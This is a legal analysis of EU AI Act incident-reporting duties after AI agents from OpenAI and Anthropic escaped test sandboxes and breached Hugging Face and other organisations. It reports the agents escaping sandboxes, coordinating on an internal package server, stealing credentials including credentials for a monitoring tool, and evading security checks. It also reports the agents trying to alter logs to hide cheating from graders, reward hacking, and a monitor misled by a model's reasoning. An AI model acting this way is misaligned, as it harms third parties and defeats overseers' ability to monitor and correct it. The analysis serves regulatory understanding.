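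More than 700 agents joined the attack, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), though early coverage described a single rogue agent. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI employees explained how the agents had worked together. According to Küsters's summary of the talk in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the agents had turned a tool that OpenAI uses to distribute code internally into a shared message board, where any agent could post a working method for the others to use.

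At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took 13 hours or less, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

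Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent, without naming OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and "an even more capable pre-release model".

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, which revealed that staff had noticed models in testing reaching the internet in late May. The report also changed the account of which model had done what. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes its statement that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". This may be the model that the July statement called "pre-release", or it may be a different one. The wording matters legally because a pre-release model is on its way to the market, while an internal-only model may never reach it.

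### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) reports that the cause was a misconfiguration that left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet. Three organisations were affected, and Anthropic described the incidents as "unauthorised access", according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

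OpenAI had cut its test environment off from the internet, but its agents found a way to connect. Anthropic had meant to cut off its environment too but left the connection open. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, told ECO that in both cases agents had escaped from their sandboxes, which is only loosely true of Anthropic's case.

When Virkkunen addressed the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October, she also mentioned similar incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

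### What the companies told the Commission

OpenAI and Anthropic informed the European Commission before they told the public. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials confirmed this to reporters on 31 July and said the companies would send more information. The officials must have meant that OpenAI told the Commission it was responsible for the attack before saying so publicly, because Hugging Face had already made the attack itself public. That would mean OpenAI contacted the Commission by 21 July at the latest.

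Financial Express calls these briefings voluntary, but the official's remark it quotes does not include that word. A company can brief a regulator voluntarily without conceding that it had to. Herbosch and Bastians also write that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. Virkkunen has since treated such disclosures as compulsory. She told ECO in November that the companies always have to report an incident, and confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so. But she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked an overall picture, so it had sent both companies further questions.

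### The case against a duty to report

The argument that OpenAI had no duty to report relies on two separate parts of the Act.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models from the Act until a company places them on the market or puts them into service. According to a recital, the Act should support innovation and respect the freedom of science. The exemption seems to apply here because OpenAI was running an internal test and the model with the largest role in the incident was unreleased.

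The other is a market requirement within Article 55 itself. The article binds providers, and a company is a model's provider only if it places the model on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes definitions under which this means supplying the model for distribution or use on the Union market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a literal reading, OpenAI is therefore not the provider of its unreleased research model, and the model is not a general-purpose AI model in law.

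Providers have a duty to report an incident during testing only if the testing exemption does not apply and the market requirement is met. According to MLex (2026), the public debate centres on the exemption. Several of the arguments for a duty to report address only one of the two conditions.

### The involvement of a released model

GPT-5.6 Sol is the simplest case because OpenAI had already released it and is therefore its provider. Article 2(8) exempts testing only until a model reaches the market, so it does not cover the tests that companies continue to run after release.

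OpenAI could reply that the version it tested was never on the market, since it ran without filters and refused less. The missing filters lend little support to this argument, because they are separate safeguards that screen for dangerous activity, and switching them off does not change the model. The reduced refusals could reflect a change to the model itself, but under the Commission's guidelines, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less is still GPT-5.6 Sol. A court could reject the guidelines on this point, but it would then have to accept that a company can take a model outside the Act by weakening its safeguards.

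OpenAI would do better to argue that GPT-5.6 Sol made little difference. If the unreleased model would have broken into Hugging Face in the same way by itself, GPT-5.6 Sol did not cause the harm. This is hard to show because the agents shared methods and intermediate results, so an agent running on one model could build on what an agent running on the other had found. The Code also requires only a reasonable suspicion that the signatory's model contributed, and OpenAI said in July that "a combination" of its models had driven the incident.

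The same reasoning applies to Anthropic for any of the three Claude models that was already on the market when it breached an outside organisation.

### Testing in real-world conditions

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, even before release. MLex notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

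The Act's wording favours the companies. It defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. This describes a deliberate trial, such as a hospital testing a diagnostic tool on real patients before it goes on sale. OpenAI had no plan to test anything on Hugging Face. The definition also refers to AI systems and does not mention models.

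The purpose of the exception supports the opposite reading, that the Act also applies when agents get out by accident. A trial in the real world exposes outsiders to an unfinished product, and the Act allows such trials of high-risk systems only under conditions that include a testing plan and, in general, the informed consent of the people involved. Nobody at Hugging Face had consented. It would be odd if the Act covered a company that openly tested its agents on outside systems but not one whose agents reached them by accident. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argued to MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

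This argument is probably stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because an environment with a live internet connection is not really simulated, whatever the company believed when it set up the test. But accepting the argument would at most remove the testing exemption. A model does not reach the market because a test of it went wrong, so the market requirement would remain for an unreleased model.

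Whatever the definition covers, the exemption arguably stopped applying when the agents left the sandbox, because Article 2(8) exempts testing and the attack on Hugging Face was not part of any test that OpenAI had designed. OpenAI would answer that an accident during a test is still part of the test. Both readings are defensible, and Article 2(8) does not make clear which is correct.

### Development and the model's lifecycle

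Several passages of the Act suggest that the duties in Article 55 begin before a model is placed on the market. Recital 115 mentions incidents caused by a model's development or use, and another recital states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. This provision carries more weight than the recitals because it is an operative part of the law.

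According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, an agent exploited a vulnerability to read a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. If this kind of training contributed to the break-in, the model's development helped cause the incident, as Recital 115 describes.

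But Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: what a company must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. References to the lifecycle show how far back the duties reach once the Act covers a model, but they do not show that it covers an unreleased one.

The lifecycle argument is still a good one for a model headed to market. Pistillo points out that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. If such a model caused a serious incident in the third month, and the duty to report began only at release, the AI Office would hear of the incident three months late, just as the model was reaching the public. The Act's classification rules also support an earlier start. The duty to notify the Commission of a large model often applies before training begins, and the Act calls the company that must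 notify a "provider" even though it has released nothing. It would be strange to read "provider" more narrowly in Article 55, where the risks are greater.

None of this helps much with a model that the company never intends to release. Such a model has a lifecycle in the ordinary sense, but that lifecycle does not include being placed on the market.

### The Commission's position

The Commission has given two accounts of when the Act applies to a model in testing, and they do not fit together easily.

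It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might itself count as placing the model on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. The recital on purely internal processes gives this some support, because it leaves room for covering models with systemic risk. But if testing a model placed it on the market, the Article 2(8) exemption for testing before placement would never apply.

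The theory works better for other kinds of internal use. If a company's engineers use an unreleased model every day to write the code for its commercial products, that use goes beyond testing and serves a commercial activity. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act applies to internal deployment of this kind unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. He describes the question as open, though, and one of his main arguments is of limited use here. It relies on the phrase "putting into service", which includes a company's own use of an AI system in the Union. The Act uses that phrase for systems, while for general-purpose models Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing on the market. The use must also have some connection with the Union, which a research team working with a model in California would not obviously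 provide.

In the other account, a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This focus on effects in Europe is consistent with the Commission's later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which, according to Uuk, included where the EU was affected.

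The official's rule is practical because it exempts ordinary research and applies when outsiders are harmed. But it is hard to find in the text, which requires a company to place a model on the market and does not mention effects on the market. OpenAI did not supply its research model to anyone at Hugging Face. The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo quotes, treats supply as making available only when the product is "intended for end use on the Union market", and an escape is not an intended supply. According to Punto Informatico, such a broad interpretation could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

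The official probably reached the right result on the Hugging Face break-in, because a released model was involved. The reasoning may not work in a case where no released model is involved. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". His criticism is fair, because a provider has only days to decide whether to report and cannot wait for the Commission to reach a view.

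### The cep and Lawfare analyses

Two published analyses reach opposite conclusions about whether the Act's reporting rules cover the Hugging Face break-in. In an August 2026 analysis for the Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, Küsters argues that they probably do not, citing both the testing exemption and the market requirement. He finds no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office, since the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

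Küsters's analysis is sound for the unreleased model, but it covers only that model. Two weeks before the Black Hat talk on which he comments, OpenAI had named GPT-5.6 Sol as a participant, and he does not discuss how the involvement of a released model changes the analysis. He also does not address the exception for real-world testing. OpenAI's technical report, published later in August, strengthened his factual premise by confirming that the unreleased model had played the largest part, but GPT-5.6 Sol had still taken part. As for the reporting channel he says is missing, OpenAI did inform the AI Office, and the Code gives signatories a procedure for doing so. Küsters does show that a company in OpenAI's position could have made a serious argument for not reporting.

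Herbosch and Bastians, writing in *Lawfare* in October, conclude that the break-in was reportable and that future incidents may not be. Both conclusions are probably right, but the first needs a qualification. An incident is reportable only if the model is covered and the harm is of a kind that counts. The model is covered because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. Whether the harm counts is less certain under the Act alone, which does not list cybersecurity breaches. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial damage as limited, and there was no physical injury. Any duty under Article 55 would therefore depend on some other harm, such as an infringement of data protection law. The break-in qualifies much more clearly under the Code, because taking over another company's production servers is a serious cybersecurity breach by any ordinary standard.

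OpenAI almost certainly had to report the break-in to honour the Code, and it may well have had to report it under the Act. It is a little alarming that the analysis would be very different if OpenAI had left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the test.

### If only the unreleased model had been involved

Suppose OpenAI had run the same test with only the unreleased model, and the agents had attacked the same servers and taken the same four repositories.

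The first question would be whether the law treats this as a separate model. If OpenAI had built it with further training from the same pre-training run as a released model, the Commission would count the two as one model. OpenAI would then be the provider of a model already on the market, and the testing exemption would not apply. OpenAI might object that the new version was far more capable than its released models, but greater capability would be an awkward reason to exempt it from a safety duty.

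If the model came from a new pre-training run, it would be a separate model, and whether OpenAI planned to release it would matter. If OpenAI did, the references to development in Article 55 and Recital 115 make a reasonable case that the duty had already begun. The Commission would still have to show that the testing exemption didn't apply, probably by arguing that the attack was no longer testing or that the escape had made it a real-world test.

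If OpenAI had built the model only for research and never meant to release it, it would probably have had no duty under Article 55(1)(c) to report the attack. The Commission could look for evidence that employees also used the model for ordinary commercial work, which might count as placing it on the market. Without such evidence, it would have to rely on the official's view that an effect on the EU market is enough, and the Act's text offers little support for that view.

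Andrš reads the Act more broadly, warning that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". This is sensible advice, because few advanced models are used only for research for long. A company that has spent a great deal of money on a model will usually want to sell it or use it in its business. But the warning does not show that the Act covers a model used only for research.

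A signatory of the Code, by contrast, has promised to report incidents throughout the entire model lifecycle, including development before a model "has been placed on the market". OpenAI could argue that this wording covers only models that eventually reach the market. But signatories have agreed to interpret the Code by its purpose, and such a narrow reading would be hard to reconcile with the Code's aim of addressing systemic risks from development. I expect the AI Office would insist on a report. If OpenAI refused, it would have broken its promise under the Code, but not clearly the law.

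The DseWiki incident may raise the same problem. According to TNW, as of September neither OpenAI nor the Commission had publicly addressed whether the market requirement means the incident doesn't have to be reported.

### Whether the law should cover testing

Küsters regards the gap as structural, because the most demanding evaluations of a model's abilities take place before it reaches the market. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is apt because a crash during a test flight can hurt people on the ground, and investigators would learn little about a new aircraft if they had to wait until it carried passengers. Lagodinsky similarly told MLex that the risk arises when the technology becomes available, which can be well before a public launch. He thinks the Act needs updating if the exemption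 is as broad as some lawyers say.

American state laws have a different gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that the Hugging Face break-in arguably did not qualify, partly because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide. A month later, the evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks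 at both companies, according to The Next Web. Their finding makes deception easier to establish, but the increased risk of catastrophe remains hard to prove.

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to give governments more insight into unreleased models. The models that developers use internally are often more capable than their products and may run with fewer safeguards, as they did in OpenAI's test. The main objection is that a company that must report whatever its tests turn up has a reason to test less, or less rigorously. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reports by skipping tests. They also suggest periodic or aggregated reports for less urgent matters.

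The objection is much weaker if the duty covers only incidents that affect people or systems outside the company. Companies would then not have to report failed experiments or contained escapes. They would also have a reason to build better sandboxes, since a company whose agents never get out would have nothing to report. The Commission official described roughly this rule to reporters, and it would be a good one if the legislators wrote it into the Act.

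As a quicker solution, Küsters proposes that the Commission and the AI Office use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from testing before release. This would help with signatories and with any provider that is unsure what the Commission expects. But guidance cannot extend Article 55 to companies or models that the Act leaves out, and a new version of the Code would bind only those who chose to sign it. Only an amendment to the Act would reliably create a duty to report incidents involving a non-signatory's unreleased research model.

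## How providers find and record incidents

A provider can report only the incidents it knows about. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. Claude models broke into outside systems as early as January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover any of these incidents until late July.

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of" and "document" relevant information as well as report it, but the Act does not explain what this involves. The Code of Practice gives more detail in two of the four measures under Commitment 9. Measure 9.1 covers how signatories find incidents, and Measure 9.4 covers how long they keep the records.

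### Where signatories have to look

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for others, including users and companies that modify the model or build products on it, to report incidents either to the signatory or directly to the AI Office.

The measure, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, has rather weak wording on outside reports. Signatories only have to tell people about direct reporting channels "if available", so a company without a channel could claim that it had nothing to tell them about. That claim would be hard to reconcile with the company's promise to implement appropriate processes, but the measure would be clearer if it required a channel.

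As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act* directed readers to one form for support questions about the Act and copyright complaints, and to a separate procedure for security incidents. It listed no form for reporting that a model had contributed to a death or an illness. OpenAI may accept such reports through its ordinary support channels, but the page did not say so.

Signatories must also consider using methods of post-market monitoring, which means watching a model from the day it reaches the market until the company withdraws it. Measure 3.5 of the Code lists eleven examples, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for finding flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use. Signatories can leave some of these out, but those that run their own products on the model must monitor it inside those products. Signatories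 must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is comparable to one that the Code treats as safe.

The Commission's first formal requests for information, on 29 August 2026, included questions about how providers monitor models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

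Post-market monitoring by definition excludes models that never reach the market, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But Commitment 9 applies to the whole model lifecycle, so the better reading is that signatories should consider the same methods for models in testing. Many of these methods will not work there, because an internal test has no customers to complain and leaves few traces on public forums unless something has already gone wrong. For internal tests, the company therefore depends almost entirely on its own logs.

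### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider can monitor a model most closely when it runs the model on its own servers, whether people use it through a chatbot or an API. Every request and response passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can log them and notice, for example, that twenty accounts are working on the same attack. It can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, which many providers hide from users.

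The provider mostly sees text. It may see that someone asked for a program to scan a network, but not whose network it was or whether a hospital lost access to its records the next day. The definition of a serious incident depends on harm, which usually happens where the provider cannot observe it. This is the best reason for Measure 9.1 to require signatories to follow the news as well as their own logs.

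If a customer hosts the model in its own data centre, the model provider may see only what the contract allows. The customer holds the users' conversations with the model and receives their complaints. If the customer's product is a high-risk AI system, the customer may have to report an incident to a national authority under Article 73, but that article does not require it to tell the model provider. Reporting channels between the two companies are therefore most useful here.

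A provider that publishes a model's weights can see almost nothing of how the model is used. Anyone can run a copy on their own computer, and can usually remove the safeguards. The provider can still search software repositories and forums, talk to researchers and respond to people who contact it. But signatories report only "to the best of their knowledge", so providers of open models may have the least to report even though they have the least control over their models.

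### Why records must exist before an incident is known

Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep documentation of all relevant information they gather under Commitment 9 for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later. If a log from 26 May 2026 helps to explain an incident on 11 July 2026, the company must keep the log until at least 11 July 2031. It must keep an analysis of the cause written on 1 March 2027 until at least 1 March 2032.

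Measure 9.4 has a gap because it covers only information that someone has already gathered as relevant, and most logs look irrelevant when a system creates them. If a company deletes its test logs after six months and learns of an incident in the seventh, it has not obviously broken the measure, but it has lost the evidence. The Code's recital on incident reporting and *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm act legal, both recognise this problem. The Code does not specify how long signatories should keep ordinary logs for this purpose.

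A log is more reliable evidence of an incident than running the model again, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt and an agent's behaviour also depends on the websites, files and messages it found. To explain an incident, investigators need to know what the agent received and did, which version of the model it used, and preferably how it reasoned.

The main objection to keeping everything is privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and employers, and EU data protection law does not allow companies to store personal data for longer than they need it. The Code makes its retention rule subject to other EU law and suggests privacy-preserving logging. The objection is much weaker for internal tests, which usually contain little personal data. Providers could reasonably keep test logs for years and customers' conversations for a much shorter time, unless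 something in a conversation looks wrong.

Providers also need to protect the logs from the models, because a log is weak evidence if the model it describes could have edited it. OpenAI writes in its August 2026 technical report that the models involved in the Hugging Face attack sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, to hide from automated graders that they had cheated. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the secrets the agents read inside OpenAI included credentials for its cybersecurity monitoring tool.

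### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents started a message board on 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note asking for it on Artifactory, the server from which agents downloaded software packages. Other agents found such notes and began replying. Between late May and mid-July, OpenAI had several chances to discover this.

| Date in 2026 | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
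|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network for open connections | Staff traced the scan to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The package server failed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Staff shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
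| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff investigated, stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July |

After the tests resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

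OpenAI probably had no duty to report the May sighting at the time. Nobody is known to have suffered a listed harm, so it was at most a near miss. But it was still the kind of information a company should keep track of, because agents were getting past a barrier that every later test would rely on.

Information about the problem was in the company but did not reach the people who needed it. A team saw the problem in May and the monitoring tool worked in June, so missing logs or alarms do not explain the failure. According to OpenAI, responders identified the message board on 27 June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of it or understand its significance. This is what the Code's recital means by "fragmented" information, although the drafters may have been thinking mainly of information split across databases.

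The Code requires signatories to assign clear responsibility for managing the response to serious incidents. It gives less guidance to the person on call in June, who had to assess an event that was not yet a serious incident and might never become one.

OpenAI arguably should have reported to the AI Office in early July. Agents had taken administrator control of a company server, which could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code even though the victim was OpenAI itself. If so, the Code's five-day limit for a first report would have ended on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face's production servers. OpenAI could answer that the breach wasn't serious because it had lost control of a single research server and rebuilt it within a day. That view was defensible on 5 July, but it would have been harder to defend if the same staff had known about the May sighting.

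Outsiders cannot fully check this history. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers give a longer period, from 26 June to 13 July, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), and say they spent six days at OpenAI's premises. Neither period includes late May, so the public has only OpenAI's account of who saw what that month, and that account does not explain what the team did next.

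OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, and estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning what to look for. Probably more important, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, staff had an alert and a correct explanation of its source, but let the test continue.

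### Anthropic's search of its old test runs

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, it checked whether its own models had ever reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 past test runs, which found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of the six affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

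Anthropic began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It could do this because it generally stores records of its benchmark tests. The earliest incident dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for months. The company acknowledges that it and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly and monitored them in real time.

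Anthropic's first search missed an incident. In a later assessment, the company explains that it had used AI agents to find the relevant records, and that the agents overlooked some tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR. The overlooked records included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. That brought the total to seven runs.

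Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records this flagged. The second search independently found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, and no others of similar or worse severity. But Anthropic was again using its own model to judge the conduct of its own models, which is one reason METR's separate investigation is valuable.

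The assessment also describes a test of whether monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the upload as having no real consequences. Anthropic says that its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch such behaviour reliably. A provider that relied only on the model's explanation could have a complete record of a serious incident and still classify it as harmless.

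Anthropic itself at first accepted that explanation too readily. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. After longer and better analysis of the same records, it now thinks that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

Anthropic emphasises that its review was proactive. It deserves credit for looking, but it did so only after another company's models had caused a public scandal. Measure 9.1 should prompt roughly this response at a minimum, since the point of following news about other companies' incidents is to make providers search for similar ones of their own. The review was also quick, which makes it difficult for other large providers to claim that searching old test logs is too much work.

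### Identifying whose agent it was

Reports from victims cannot fill every gap in a provider's monitoring, because some victims never notice the attack. Anthropic tried to contact three organisations in July and reached two, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

Hugging Face did notice, but did not publicly identify whose agent it was. An agent does not have to reveal which model it runs on. OpenAI's agents also reached Hugging Face indirectly. They used login details that other people had accidentally published, sent traffic through an application belonging to another company's customer, and stored stolen material in a stranger's account on a third service. Tracing the traffic back one step would have led to an innocent party.

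The two companies linked the agents to the attack on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same third-party account. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

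Neither company could have attributed the attack alone. It might have remained unattributed for much longer if OpenAI's agents had deleted the stolen credentials or Hugging Face had kept poorer records. A provider that does not know its model was involved in an incident has no reason to report it. In November, Virkkunen told ECO that AI companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

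The Code lists a possible remedy, model identifiers, among its examples of safety measures, along with tools for monitoring incidents among agents. An identifier would help a website owner decide which company to contact about an ordinary agent that had malfunctioned. It would help less with an agent that was hiding its origin, or with a criminal who had downloaded a model and removed the identifier. Signatories also don't have to use identifiers, because the Code gives them only as an example.

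### Whistleblowers and complaints

The AI Office can get information from whistleblowers as well as providers, through a tool it launched at the end of November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can anonymously submit documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

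The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a dedicated channel in July 2025 because they considered existing protection for whistleblowers inadequate. They wanted the channel to give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels, including response deadlines. The Commission's description of the tool mentions anonymity but no deadline. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, people who used the tool in its first eight months had no legal protection from retaliation under the Act, because that protection began only in August 2026.

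A member of the OpenAI team that saw agents reach the internet in May could probably have used the tool. But it is designed for reporting suspected violations of the Act, and it is not clear that anything that happened in May was a violation. An employee would have had to suspect that OpenAI was failing to control a risk when even its incident responders had not understood the problem. The tool is better suited to someone who knows that their employer has decided not to report a serious incident.

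Under Article 89(2), companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain to the Commission through a separate channel if they think the model's provider has broken its obligations, including the duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and provide enough information for the Commission to assess it. They cannot complain anonymously, and although the Commission promises confidentiality, a small company may hesitate to accuse the supplier on which its product depends. The company will also rarely know whether the provider has reported an incident, because providers do not have to publish their reports. The channel covers only providers that have placed the model on the EU market, so it is of little use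 for a model in testing.

The public has no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it covers AI systems and expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The researchers who discovered the messages on DseWiki could not have used it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report an incident. Nor could a victim such as Hugging Face. It would have qualified for the downstream channel only if it had built a system on the model involved, and it would first have had to find out which model that was. Either could have written informally to the AI Office, which could have followed up with the provider. Providers are expected to learn about incidents from third parties under the Act, so it is strange that most third parties have no formal way to tell the regulator.

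## What is reported, to whom and by when

The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not set a deadline in days. The stages and day counts below come from the Code of Practice, and only its signatories have promised to follow them. Measure 9.2 lists the contents of a report, and Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for the initial, intermediate and final reports.

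### The deadlines

The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm. The later deadlines are the same for every incident.

| Report | When a signatory owes it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Initial | Serious cybersecurity breach, including loss of model weights | 5 days after the same point |
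| Initial | Death of a person | 10 days after the same point |
| Initial | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days after the same point |
| Intermediate | While the incident is unresolved | At least every four weeks after the initial report |
| Final | Once the incident is resolved | 60 days after resolution |

Signatories to the Code have two days to report an incident involving infrastructure, five for a cyberattack, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. The drafters of the Code added the five-day limit, and the others match those that Article 73 sets for high-risk AI systems. The order presumably reflects how quickly the damage can spread. A stolen model or a failing power grid can do more harm every day, while it often takes longer to find out whether a chatbot contributed to someone's death. But this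 reasoning is weaker if the chatbot is giving the same dangerous advice to thousands of other people.

The time limits in Measure 9.3 are probably in calendar days, which include weekends. Samwald and colleagues write only "days" there, but they use "business days" elsewhere in the same chapter, for example for giving the AI Office access to a signatory's Safety and Security Framework.

The deadlines are also outer limits. Commitment 9 of the Code, as reproduced on an unofficial website by one of its vice-chairs (Zacherl, 2025), repeats the Act's phrase "without undue delay", and the measure requires reports to arrive "not later than" set dates. A signatory that has everything it needs on the first day should therefore not wait until the fifteenth, though in practice the AI Office would find it hard to criticise a report that arrived within the limit.

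An incident can cause several harms with different reporting deadlines. Suppose a signatory learns on 1 March that criminals used its model to break into a hospital's network, and that a patient died as a result. The report on the breach is due by 6 March and the report on the death by 11 March. If the attack also did irreversible damage to the hospital's operations, the report on that damage is due by 3 March. The signatory can cover all the harms in one report sent by the earliest of these dates.

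If the patient dies on 20 March, after the first report, it is less clear when the signatory must report the death. The signatory could treat it as new information about a reported incident and include it in the next four-weekly update, which might not be due until early April. But Measure 9.3 sets a separate deadline for deaths, so it would be safer to report the death within ten days of learning that the attack had contributed to it.

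### When the clock starts

The time limits run from when a signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident", so knowing about the harm alone does not start them. Article 73 is stricter because its limits run from the day the provider of a high-risk system becomes aware of the incident itself.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. Under a rule like the one in Article 73, the reporting period would have started by 17 July, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack as a customer, but under the Code it started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

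The Code's rule is fairer to model providers. They regularly hear about cyberattacks and deaths in the news, usually with no reason to think their models played a part. If the deadline were counted from the harm, it would often pass before the provider knew its model was involved.

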